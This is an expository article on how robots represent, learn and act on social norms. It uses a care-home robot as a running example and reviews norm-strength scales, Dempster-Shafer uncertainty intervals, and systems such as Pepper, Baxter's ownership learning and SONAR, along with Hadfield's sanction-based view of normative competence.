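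The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. A value of 0.5 might mean that everyone regards an action as optional, that half the residents insist on it and the other half object, or that the robot has no idea. The interval would be narrow in the first case and wide in the other two. However, a wide interval could still result from either disagreement or ignorance, and these call for different behaviour. A robot that knows too little should keep watching or ask someone, whereas if the residents disagree, further observation will only confirm the disagreement.

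Using the interval for prevalence makes this worse. Suppose half the carers skip hand-washing on busy days, and the robot has watched them for a year. It has a precise, low estimate of how prevalent hand-washing is, but it may have no doubt that the home requires it. A single interval can't represent both.

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, represents a norm's type separately from its uncertainty. It uses different operators for obligatory, forbidden and permitted, and attaches an interval to each norm using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that lets an agent leave part of its belief uncommitted. In the paper's library example, the norm that talking is forbidden has the interval [0.3, 0.6]. This means the agent has support of 0.3 for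 the norm (the lower figure) and 0.4 against it (1 minus the upper figure), and leaves the remaining 0.3 uncommitted. The norm that a person in the library must be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1].

This format can represent ignorance, but not how strong a norm is. An interval of [0.9, 1] on a prohibition means the agent is confident the prohibition exists, but it could be just as confident if the household only mildly disapproved of using Ruth's chair. Malle concludes in his 2020 paper that formal models need either far more operators or a strength parameter for the main ones. Type, strength, prevalence and the state of the evidence can vary independently, so the safest design would store each separately. A single scale could still be a convenient summary for choosing an action.

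Malle leaves open whether his scale of norm strength is ordinal, which would give only the order of the terms, or interval, which would also make the distances between them meaningful. A robot that adds up the severity of norm violations needs an interval scale. With an ordinal scale, it could rank "forbidden" above "frowned upon" but couldn't calculate how many frowned-upon actions are as bad as one forbidden action.

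### How a context activates norms

People seem to find the relevant norms very quickly. Malle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the sight of a library activated the norm of being quiet. They describe two ways a robot might do something similar.

The robot could classify the whole context first. It would notice armchairs, a television and several residents, conclude that it is probably in the lounge in the afternoon, and activate all the norms it has stored for that context. This would also activate norms with no visible cue, such as the one about Ruth's illness. But if the robot misjudged the context, it would get many norms wrong at once. For example, when the residents hold a memorial service in the lounge, the room looks much the same but people expect different behaviour.

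Alternatively, the robot could let single features activate single norms without deciding what kind of context it is in. The remote would activate the norm about asking, and the armchair the norm about leaving it empty. This works if the features that occur together activate norms that suit the occasion. An unfamiliar room would be less of a problem, because the robot could still respond to the objects it recognised. However, many norms depend on relations among people. A nurse may discuss Ruth's illness with her in the lounge when they are alone, but not when another resident is sitting nearby, and no single object distinguishes the two situations. According to the 2019 paper, the artificial agents of its time could not yet recognise such relations.

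The two methods can also work together. If a few objects activate norms that the robot has encountered only in the lounge, those norms are evidence that it is in the lounge. It can then look for further signs of that context and predict which other norms apply. This works better when norms are more specific to their contexts, so it would work better with prescriptions than with prohibitions.

Participants in the 2021 experiments took 1,087 milliseconds on average to accept a prescription that belonged to the scene in front of them, and 1,330 to accept one from another scene. Permissions followed the same pattern. For prohibitions, people took longer over those that belonged to the scene (1,522 milliseconds) than over those from other scenes (1,374). Malle and colleagues suggest that a scene activates its prescriptions at once, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider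 the action. It would be inefficient for a trip to the beach to activate the ban on murder if nobody was considering it. The results don't show whether people classify the whole scene or respond to features such as shelves, since a picture of a library contains both.

### From norms to plans

In the scheme that Malle and colleagues propose, each type of norm affects the robot's planning differently. Prescriptions create goals, and stronger demand gives a goal higher priority. Permissions confirm goals the robot already has. Prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal when doing so would involve a prohibited action or consequence.

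At teatime, for example, the robot enters the lounge with a trolley. The hand-washing norm creates a high-priority goal, so the robot washes its hands before it serves food. It also has the goal of getting more light to see the cups, and the permission to switch on a lamp confirms that goal. It had planned to rest the tray on Ruth's empty armchair, but the prohibition rules that out, so it uses the table.

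Then a resident asks whether Ruth is ill again. The prescription to answer questions creates a goal, but a full answer would break the prohibition on discussing illness. The prohibition is stronger, because its value in the table is 0.48 from the middle of the scale and the prescription's is 0.39. A robot that only added up everyone's satisfaction would have told the resident, but this one replies that it can't discuss that and suggests asking Ruth.

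Checking every possible plan against every norm would take too long. If the robot chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million possible plans, and checking each against 500 norms would take nearly five billion comparisons. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot should rely mostly on context-specific prescriptions, because these are usually few and safe to pursue. If a goal matches none of them, the robot could ask for clarification.

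This suits a robot with a narrow job, but a more general assistant would probably ask too often, because much of what residents want, such as a different channel or a cushion, is permitted but not prescribed. Prescriptions are not always safe either, as the question about Ruth shows. The robot would still have to check prohibitions before acting, though it could do so one action at a time, as people seem to do.

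Engineers have implemented parts of this scheme. Ribino and Lodato, of Italy's National Research Council, describe a robot that changes its plan by adding actions that social norms make desirable and deleting those they make undesirable. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) argues that robots could implement properties of human norms using behaviour trees, in which a robot repeatedly works through a branching set of conditions and actions. The paper also discusses unsolved challenges.

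### The case for storing norms explicitly

Suppose that a robot has learned from rewards alone to ask before changing the channel, and a new resident wants to know why it didn't just change it. The robot can report only that asking had the highest expected reward, because it has no record that people in this home ask first. Malle and colleagues make this their main argument against methods that learn only how to behave. Such an agent can express only that an action is the best one in its context, whether the reason is a norm, a desire, a habit or physical convenience.

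Such an agent also can't recognise a conflict between norms. It would choose the action with the highest score without recognising that it broke a norm, so it would have no reason to apologise and no way to ask the manager which norm should take priority. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, add that an agent needs a moral vocabulary to represent norms, use them in its judgments and communicate about them. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives the everyday example of Google Assistant, which he says doesn't yet know that it shouldn't tell him the weather while he is asleep, or why.

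Explicit records would also be easier for staff to check. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* uses the term "illusory norm" for an instruction that an agent takes to be a norm although the community neither follows it nor expects others to. If the robot wrongly concluded that nobody may sit in the lounge after eight, a carer could find that record and delete it. The error would be much harder to find in a neural network's weights.

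The argument is convincing against a robot that has only a learned policy or a single overall reward, but weaker against one whose reward has separate, labelled terms. If the designers include a penalty called "touched the remote without asking", the robot can report which penalties it weighed against each other. But a term like that is very close to an explicit norm, and the size of the penalty is the norm's strength.

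People also follow many norms that they have never put into words, such as how close to stand to a stranger. It isn't clear what form those norms take in the mind, or whether they resemble rules at all. Storing explicit statements of norms may therefore not be necessary for following them, or even for explaining behaviour, since people sometimes put a norm into words for the first time when someone asks. A robot might do the same, but its explanation would be reliable only if whatever produced it had also guided the action. Explicit storage makes that possible, provided the robot uses the same records to plan its actions and to explain them.

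Arnold and Scheutz (2022) raise a different difficulty in *Extended Norms*, even though Scheutz helped develop the explicit proposal. They argue that norms may be incompletely specified and may need negotiation, and that the principles behind them may become accessible only through what the agent does and how people interact with it. For example, people might not decide whether the robot counts as staff until a nurse first sends it to the medicine room, in which case the designers couldn't have stored the answer in advance.

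Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach in which researchers identify the norms for a particular role and community, build them into the robot as a starting package, and let it revise them through instruction, observation, people's approval and disapproval, and requests for advice. People pick up norms in several ways, however, and Ghanadan said the uncertainty in such data makes it "extremely difficult" for machines to learn them.

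## How robots have been taught explicit norms

The most direct way for a robot to learn a norm is to ask someone. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a camera in its head. They drove it to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on the Penn State University campus. In each room, Pepper guessed the type of room and then asked the experimenter up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there.

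Pepper recognised a room by turning its head and filming for 20 seconds. A neural network already trained on photographs of places converted each image into a list of numbers, and the software grouped similar images and stored each group's average. In the next room, Pepper compared the new images with these averages to decide whether it already knew this kind of room. The experimenter then typed in the correct label. Pepper identified four of the five new kinds of room as new, and correctly named four of the five rooms of a kind it already knew. Learning a room took about 58 seconds, and the three questions took another ten seconds.

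The questions covered six actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Pepper chose among them at random. It recorded the interval [0, 0] for that action in that kind of room after a "no", and [1, 1] after a "yes". In the first library, for example, the experimenter said that Pepper may not talk quietly, so Pepper recorded [0, 0]. In the second library the experimenter said that it may, and Pepper changed the interval to [0, 0.5].

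Pepper ended up with intervals of [0, 0] or [1, 1], indicating certainty, for 18 of its 24 norms, but only because it had asked about each of those 18 once. It could ask at most 30 questions, three in each of ten rooms, so at most six could repeat an earlier question. The other six intervals reflect conflicting answers, so every time Pepper repeated a question in another room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer.

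Pepper also asked only whether actions were permitted, although its software can represent obligations and prohibitions too. A robot can learn that it may be quiet in a library without learning that it must be.

### How the uncertainty intervals work

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Sarathy and colleagues had also used for norms. The theory starts with a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. If the question is whether the robot in the care home may use Ruth's armchair, the possible answers are "permitted" and "not permitted". Each piece of evidence spreads a total of 1, called mass, over sets of answers. Mass on the set {permitted} supports that answer, while mass on the set {permitted, not permitted} stays uncommitted. Ordinary probability theory would have to divide that mass between the two answers.

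The belief in an answer is the mass that supports it. Its plausibility is 1 minus the mass that supports the alternatives. The interval runs from belief to plausibility. For "permitted", an interval of [0, 1] means the robot has no evidence, [1, 1] means it is certain the action is permitted, and [0, 0] means it is certain the action is not. Pepper's [0, 0.5] means half the mass supports "not permitted", none supports "permitted", and the rest is uncommitted.

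Ayub and Wagner report how Pepper's intervals changed but give no formula for the change, and with two rooms of each kind Pepper never received a third answer. A formula does appear in work by Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, whose program learns norms from written sentences. They use Dempster's rule, which combines the masses m₁ and m₂ from two sources:

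m(C) = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B) / (1 − K), summing over all A and B whose overlap is C

The robot multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second, and assigns the product to the answers that their two sets share. If the sets share no answers, the sources conflict, and K is the total of the products for such pairs. The rule discards those products and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

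Olson and Forbus give every statement a mass of 0.9 on the answer it supports and leave 0.1 uncommitted, because they never trust a source completely. Suppose a carer tells the robot not to use Ruth's chair. The interval for "not permitted" is then [0.9, 1]. A second carer agrees, so the uncommitted mass shrinks to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the interval becomes [0.99, 1]. Then a visitor tells the robot to go ahead and use it:

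| Evidence so far | Visitor's statement | Product | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not permitted, 0.99 | Permitted, 0.9 | 0.891 | Conflict, discarded |
| Not permitted, 0.99 | Uncommitted, 0.1 | 0.099 | Not permitted |
| Uncommitted, 0.01 | Permitted, 0.9 | 0.009 | Permitted |
| Uncommitted, 0.01 | Uncommitted, 0.1 | 0.001 | Neither |

The last three products add up to 0.109. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.908 for "not permitted", 0.083 for "permitted" and 0.009 uncommitted, so the interval for "not permitted" is now [0.908, 0.917]. Its midpoint is about 0.91, just above the 0.9 that Olson and Forbus's program requires to accept an answer, so the robot would still leave the chair alone. A second visitor who disagreed with the carers would lower the midpoint to 0.5.

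Starting at [0, 0] or [1, 1] after one answer, as Pepper did, would be a serious mistake under this rule. A robot that is certain the chair is off limits has no uncommitted mass. When someone tells it that the chair is fine, the rule discards the conflicting product and scales the remainder back up to 1, so the robot stays certain no matter how many people contradict the first answer. If the robot treats the second answer as certain too, all the mass conflicts and the formula divides by zero.

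Pepper's intervals did move, so Ayub and Wagner must have used a different rule, but that rule also has a drawback. A "no" followed by a "yes" produced [0, 0.5], and the intervals of [0.5, 1] elsewhere in the results presumably came from a "yes" followed by a "no". If so, the rule favours whichever answer Pepper hears first. Dempster's rule gives about [0.47, 0.53] in either order. Order shouldn't matter in a care home, where the first person the robot meets could be a confused resident or a visitor.

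Dempster's rule also separates ignorance from disagreement. If nobody has told the robot anything, the interval is [0, 1], and if people disagree, it is narrow and near the middle. But the rule assumes that the sources are independent. If both carers were repeating what the manager had told them, the second carer's report would add almost no information, but the robot would count it in full.

### Learning norms from sentences

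Olson and Forbus's program turns each sentence into a record with slots for a behaviour, a context, an evaluation and a prevalence. "You should not eat on the bus" sets the evaluation of eating on the bus to impermissible, and "People rarely eat on the bus" sets its prevalence to rarely. The program uses hand-written rules to find words such as "should" and "often", then the action and place that go with them. It treats "can" and "may" as meaning that an action is optional, on the assumption that a speaker who thought it was required would have used a stronger word.

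This design represents what people demand separately from what they do, instead of using one interval for both. Olson and Forbus also allow the two to differ. They point out that cheating is common although most people consider it impermissible, and they still count the rule against it as a norm. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, the rule would be a norm only if enough people also followed it.

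In Olson and Forbus's main example, a bus driver tells the program that it may eat on the bus, two friends tell it not to, a stranger advises it to eat, and a sign permits it. With the masses they use, the belief that eating is permitted starts at 0.9 after the driver speaks, drops to 0.47 and then 0.08 after the friends speak, and rises to 0.15 after the stranger's advice and 0.52 after the sign. Olson and Forbus recognise that telling reliable sources from unreliable ones is important, but their program gives every source the same mass, so the driver's word counts for no more than the stranger's, although the driver is much more likely to know.

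The researchers tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed a norm or a common practice and 135 that didn't, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It found all 100 and wrongly extracted a norm from four of the others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers wrote or simplified many of the sentences, made sure that they contained the patterns the rules detect, and asked about the same sentences afterwards. A carer is more likely to say "oh, we don't really do that in here", which names neither the action nor the place.

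The program also loses the strength of a norm, because "should" and "must" both become "obligatory".

Dempster-Shafer theory could let a robot learn from vaguer evidence, such as people's reactions, but the 2022 program uses only explicit statements. Olson and Forbus describe a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and notices that nobody objects. The adults' silence suggests that throwing shells is either optional or obligatory but doesn't show which, and the theory can assign mass to the pair of possibilities.

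### From single objects to a rule about ownership

Pepper and the sentence program keep a separate record for each action in each place, but a person would generalise. If Ruth stopped someone from throwing out her magazine, that person would probably also leave other residents' magazines, cups and slippers alone. Scassellati, who had earlier worked on Cog, helped to build a system that lets a robot generalise like this. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes how the system enables Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to learn both who owns what and what ownership forbids.

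The system stores three kinds of information. It has general rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means it must not throw away anything that belongs to someone. It has permissions for particular objects, such as "you may not pick up this cup". It also has the probability that each person owns each object. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule against throwing away owned objects applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeys if that strength is higher than a threshold its user has set.

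Suppose a carer has let the robot throw away a newspaper that belongs to nobody, and now forbids it to throw away Ruth's magazine. The system starts with a rule that forbids throwing away anything. It then searches for conditions to add, such as an owner, a colour or a location, so that the rule still covers the magazine but not the newspaper. It keeps the rule if the rule still covers only a few permitted objects. If someone later permits an action that the rule forbids, the system adds an exception.

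A robot can rarely tell from one example why an object is off limits. The magazine might be off limits because someone owns it, because Ruth in particular owns it, or because it is red. If someone also forbids the robot to throw away another resident's blue cup, the first explanation becomes more likely. People can also state a rule directly. If the rule contradicts earlier permissions, the system narrows it, since "don't touch my stuff" often means "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it".

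The robot can also reason in the other direction, from a prohibition to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that someone owns a cup, and a carer tells it not to throw the cup away. If its only relevant rule forbids throwing away owned objects, the probability that someone owns the cup rises to 1. Now suppose it also has a rule against throwing away anything on the dresser, and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the cup counts as being on the dresser. The chance that at least one rule applies is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The probability that someone owns the cup therefore rises only to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

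An unexpected prohibition could mean that the robot is wrong about who owns the object or that it is missing a rule. Tan and colleagues use a simple cut-off to choose between these explanations. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given contradict the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its estimate of who owns the object.

They tested rule learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three possible owners. The system had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. When it was given permissions for half the blocks and knew who owned each one, its rules predicted what was forbidden with 94.5% accuracy, while assuming that everything is allowed would have been 58.3% accurate. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain owners, the accuracy of its rules fell to 76.1%.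 The rules it learned in such conditions often differed considerably from the real ones even when they predicted correctly, so they might fail on new objects.

When the robot had to throw away everything the rules allowed, and a simulated instructor corrected it each time, it made an average of 6.3 mistakes over the 20 blocks. It would have made 15 if it had assumed that everything was allowed.

Tan and colleagues also filmed Baxter with real objects. Baxter tries to throw away a red object, stops when its user says "No Baxter, that's mine!", and leaves the other red objects alone. It later refuses when a second person tells it to throw away one of the user's objects. But when the second person claims to be the object's sole owner, Baxter accepts the claim and throws it away. A robot in a care home would need a better way to settle such claims, since residents with dementia may sincerely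 claim things that belong to others.

The system has other limits too. It learns only what the robot itself must not do, and it has no concept of borrowing.

### Collecting a community's norms and teaching them

These robots start with no norms. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to collect the starting set of norms that Malle's group recommends. Before the robot arrives, community members name norms for pictures of the places where it will work and then judge whether suggested norms apply, as participants did in the 2021 study. For a nursing robot, the researchers would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people affected.

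The result is a starting norm base, which links each context to the actions that matter there and records how strongly people demand or forbid each one. The robot then improves this norm base in a game with human teachers. A teacher might tell the robot that it is at the front desk and that a nurse wants it to take Ms. Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them. The robot may have misjudged the context, left out a norm, or given a norm the wrong strength, and each mistake needs a different correction.

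A game is particularly useful for teaching prohibitions because the robot can propose something forbidden without harming anyone. A robot that only watches well-behaved people will rarely see a violation.

Malle and colleagues also suggest treating efficiency as another norm. As an example, they give "be efficient" a strength of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. If knocking had a strength of 0.6, a robot in a hurry would still knock, because that norm is stronger. The robot gets penalties for breaking norms but no rewards for obeying them, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards just by not doing forbidden things.

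When Malle and colleagues published this method in 2020, they had not yet fully tested it. They had tried the two collection tasks with 80 and 100 participants, but only on general scenes such as a beach. The method depends on asking the community the robot will join, and nurses or care-home residents might agree with one another more or less than these participants did.

Later work looked at how people teach. A teacher can instruct the robot by telling it what to do, or evaluate what it did or plans to do. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting and could choose either method at each step; 89.5% used both. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people choose partly based on how expert the robot seems and how well it is learning. In a conference poster, *When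 People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) add that people also respond to their growing trust in the robot. This could cause problems if a robot's early success leads its teacher to trust it more than it deserves and stop explaining things.

A robot should therefore be able to learn from both methods. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, designed an algorithm that does. The robot moves around a grid of 50 coloured cells and has to reach a goal while staying out of cells of a prohibited colour. It learns a reward for each colour and derives its policy, π, from those rewards. After an instruction, it adjusts the rewards to make the instructed action more probable. After a score f for taking action a in state s, it adjusts them to reduce

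−f × log π(a | s)

A positive score makes the action more probable in that state, and a negative score makes it less probable.

The teachers in this experiment were computer programs that mixed the two methods at random. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation, although the exact mix made only a modest difference. What the teacher judged mattered more. Some teachers scored the long-term consequences of the robot's current behaviour, but the robot treated each score as a judgement of its last move. Robots with this kind of teacher either reached the goal but broke norms on the way, or kept to the norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Robots learned better from a teacher that judged only the latest step. A carer who sighs at the robot because the whole breakfast round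 is going badly could confuse it in the same way.

Malle helped to develop both this algorithm and the view that a robot should store its norms explicitly, but the algorithm does not store them that way. The robot learns a low reward for one colour and has no record that people forbid entering cells of that colour. With only five colours, an engineer could still work out the rule from the rewards.

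### Acting on norms in a conversation

The work described so far is mostly about acquiring norms. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) concentrates on following them while talking to someone. SONAR is control software, tested on Nao, a small humanoid robot. The software repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, works out which norms apply, chooses goals and plans that fit them, and acts. For example, one norm obliges the robot to greet anyone it sees at a social distance and hasn't yet greeted, so it adopts the goal of greeting them. Another prohibits starting a topic before the greeting.

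SONAR uses fuzzy logic for terms with no sharp boundary. A distance of two metres might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. A low distance suggests a personal conversation, and a medium distance suggests a social one. The robot lowers its voice accordingly. A language model, DialoGPT-medium, generates much of what the robot says, but the researchers wrote the norms as rules.

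In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to two versions of the robot, one with these norms and one that only replied through the language model. They greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat, told it a secret, showed interest in an object, and said goodbye. The robot with norms greeted people properly in 96% of sessions and became suitably deferential to the captain in all of them. It responded well to the secret in 72%, to the goodbye in 64%, and to interest in an object in 52%. The figure for secrets counts five people who never told one as failures; the robot responded well to 18 of the 20 who did.

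It also often mistimed correct behavior. On 11 occasions it began treating someone as a captain too early, because its rule was triggered by the presence of a captain's hat, whether or not anyone was wearing it. This problem comes from letting a single object activate a norm, one of the two methods Malle and colleagues had considered. Checking norms added little time, increasing the average reply time from 1.53 to 1.87 seconds.

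Participants found the version with norms more sociable and considerate, enjoyed the conversation more and trusted the robot more. But only this version asked questions, brought up objects in the room and followed people's gaze. The participants may have liked having a more active partner, whether or not it followed norms.

SONAR can also adjust what its terms mean. If it observes people talking, it can shift its range for "medium distance" towards the average distance they keep, and widen or narrow the range according to how much that distance varies. It can't learn a new rule this way. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad turned this feature off for the conversations and tested it only in simulation. The adjustment is based on how far apart people usually stand, which may differ from the distance they would insist on.

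### What the systems need from people, and where they were tested

| System | What people provide | What it can generalise | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper (Ayub and Wagner) | Up to three yes-or-no answers per room | From one room to others of the same kind | Ten rooms of five kinds |
| Sentence program (Olson and Forbus) | Explicit statements about norms and habits | Little beyond the stated action and place | 235 written sentences, no robot |
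| Ownership robot (Tan and colleagues) | Permissions for single objects, or a general rule | To objects that share an owner, colour or location | One simulated workspace and a filmed demonstration |
| Grid learner (Hsiung and colleagues) | Instructions and scores | To cells of the same colour | One simulated grid |
| SONAR (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad) | Rules written in advance, plus observed distances | To new people who trigger the same rules | One conversation scenario in meeting rooms |

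Pepper requires the least from people at any one time, but its method would scale badly. In a home with 20 kinds of setting, a robot with 50 possible actions would face 1,000 combinations. At three questions per visit, it would need over 330 visits to ask about each combination once, and Pepper's results suggest that one answer isn't enough. The ownership robot could cover many of those combinations with a single rule, because its designers had already given it the concept of an owner. But it couldn't discover that staff don't discuss a resident's illness in front of others, because it has no concept of illness or of who is listening.

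Only the ownership robot both learned norms and acted on them with real objects. The people teaching it in the film were two of its developers. Pepper learned permissions but never used them to choose an action, and SONAR followed norms in live conversations but didn't learn them there. None of these experiments put a robot among people who already shared a set of norms and then checked whether it had learned them. Many people in such a group would never think to explain a norm to the robot, but they would frown when it broke one.

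## The view that a robot should learn what its community enforces

Suppose the robot shows a visitor to Ruth's armchair, and two residents frown. Nobody had thought to mention the chair, but the robot could now work out that it is off limits. A third view is that robots should learn norms mainly in this way. It holds that norms are patterns of behaviour that a group's members maintain by punishing the same acts, so a newcomer should find out what the group punishes.

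Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, developed this view with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Rakshit Trivedi and others. They argue that a machine needs "normative competence", the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust its later behaviour. In the example, the robot has to notice the frowns, connect them with the chair rather than with the noise of its motor, and offer the next visitor a different seat.

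Hadfield argues that a fixed list of norms can't replace this ability. Nobody can foresee every situation the robot will meet, and the norms people use to fill gaps in the list are also incomplete. Norms also change. After Ruth's death, the residents might keep her chair empty for a month or let someone else have it, and nobody could have written down in advance which they would do.

The argument works well against a fixed list of norms, but Malle and colleagues also want the robot to keep revising its norms. The two views differ mainly in how much the robot knows at the start and how much it relies on sanctions. Designers could also write principles that leave room for judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses the AI company Anthropic's constitution for its models, and says that a document favouring judgment over rules is, in principle, more robust to change.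 But even a robot with excellent judgment would need to find out what the residents had decided about the chair.

### Why people punish, and how they agree on what to punish

The view rests on a model that Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. They try to explain why people punish, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. They start with punishment because even selfish people will avoid a behaviour that others reliably punish.

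This view focuses on third-party punishment, which comes from someone the violation didn't harm. If a visitor takes Ruth's chair and another resident tells the visitor to move, that is third-party punishment, whereas Ruth would be defending herself if she complained. Third-party punishment includes mockery, criticism and exclusion, and the person who does it usually has something to lose. The resident who speaks up risks an argument over a chair that isn't his.

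Researchers don't agree on why people punish wrongdoers even when doing so leaves them worse off. People may have an innate taste for it, or their group may punish members who don't do it. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people do it to signal that they still support the group's rules, which helps keep those rules from collapsing.

People also have to punish the same things. If half the residents scolded anyone who changed the channel and the other half scolded anyone who objected, nobody could predict what would get them into trouble. The model therefore includes a "classification institution", whatever sorts behaviour into punishable and not punishable for the whole group. In a small group this may just be gossip. Larger and more varied groups disagree more often, so they need an identifiable authority, such as a court or, in the home, the manager.

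The authority in this model can't force anyone to do anything, and its decisions matter only if ordinary members act on them. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that to keep members' support it needs qualities including stability, clarity, generality, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. An authority with these qualities can also change a rule without causing confusion. If the manager announces that the television goes off at ten, everyone can start enforcing the new rule that evening.

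The robot should therefore learn whose word has authority, as well as watch whom people punish. Olson and Forbus's program gave a bus driver's word no more weight than a stranger's. Under the Hadfield-Weingast model, the driver's word should carry more weight because the other passengers are likely to back it up.

### The impartial spectator

Hadfield and her co-authors compare normative competence to the "impartial spectator" described by the 18th-century philosopher Adam Smith. Smith thought that each of us imagines a fair-minded, well-informed observer who judges our conduct by the community's standards. In his view, a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would blame them. A robot with an equivalent of this spectator would predict how the community would classify an action and how likely people are to punish it, and would adjust its behaviour accordingly.

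Those two predictions can differ. At three in the morning, the robot could enter Ruth's room without knocking while she slept, and nobody would find out. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore distinguish competence from compliance. They define an agent as competent to within ε if

E[V*(θ) − V(π, θ)] ≤ ε

Here θ is a community's norms and its ways of punishing violations, and the average is over the communities the agent might join. V(π, θ) is what the agent's policy π earns in that community after punishments, and V*(θ) is what an agent that already knew the norms would earn. Compliance depends instead on how many more punishable actions the agent takes than someone who keeps to the community's norms, whether or not anyone notices. A robot that skips knocking only when Ruth is asleep could be fully competent but would comply poorly.

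If an agent can discover a norm only by breaking it, ε can't fall to zero. This might be acceptable for the armchair, but no home would let a robot learn the medicine room rule by being punished for breaking it. For serious norms, the robot would have to learn from others' mistakes or ask.

### Why arbitrary norms matter

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules from what they call silly rules. A speed limit is an important rule because other people are safer when drivers keep to it. Silly rules, such as dress codes, bring others no material benefit, although people may still take offence at a violation and punish it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that such rules aren't silly to the people who follow them, and "arbitrary norm" is a more neutral name.

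The main example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep only the steps that make an arrow work, which would violate Awá norms. The best evidence that these are norms is how the Awá treat one man whose arrows have bright feathers and are 2.3 metres long, when other men's are at most 1.7 metres. They mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

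Arbitrary norms can also show a newcomer whether a group punishes violations. A new carer might wait months to see whether anyone steps in when one resident bullies another. But if the residents dress smartly for Sunday lunch and tease anyone who arrives in slippers, she would learn within a week or two that people there enforce their rules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this idea into a simulation. In each interaction, two members of a group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who might break a rule. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 when not. If the rule is arbitrary, the victim gains and loses nothing. Punishers lose a small amount each time for signaling that they are punishers. Members can leave the group, after which they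 receive 0.

Ignoring the signalling cost, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the real share, so they estimate it as

α / (α + β)

where α counts the punishers they have met and β the non-punishers, on top of starting values that represent earlier experience. With starting values of 30 and 20, the estimate is 0.6, and meeting two non-punishers lowers it only to 0.58. With starting values of 1.2 and 0.8, the estimate is also 0.6, but the same two meetings lower it to 0.3. A member with so little confidence could leave a good group because of bad luck.

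Arbitrary rules reduce this risk by adding observations in which the victim loses nothing, on top of those from important interactions. When nine interactions in ten concern arbitrary rules, a member observes about ten bystanders for each important interaction.

The researchers ran 1,000 groups of 100 agents in each of three situations:

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting values | Effect of many cheap arbitrary rules |
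|---|---|---|---|
| Members are confident, rightly | 0.6 | 30 and 20 | No benefit, and harm as the cost rises |
| Members lose confidence for no reason | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 | More groups survive |
| Punishers really are too few | 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups break up sooner, which is better for members |

In the second situation, when nine in ten interactions were arbitrary, about 75% of groups survived until each member could expect to have had 250 important interactions. They had 50 members on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing. The benefit depends on arbitrary rules having a low signalling cost. In the first situation, with a signalling cost of 0.02, the groups with the most arbitrary rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

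The agents in this simulation know every rule from the start and only have to learn whether others enforce them. A robot would have to learn the rules too. The result also depends on the assumption that each member punishes either every violation or none. In a real home, the residents who tease people about slippers may ignore bullying, and a newcomer who had watched them at Sunday lunch would be too confident that they would punish it.

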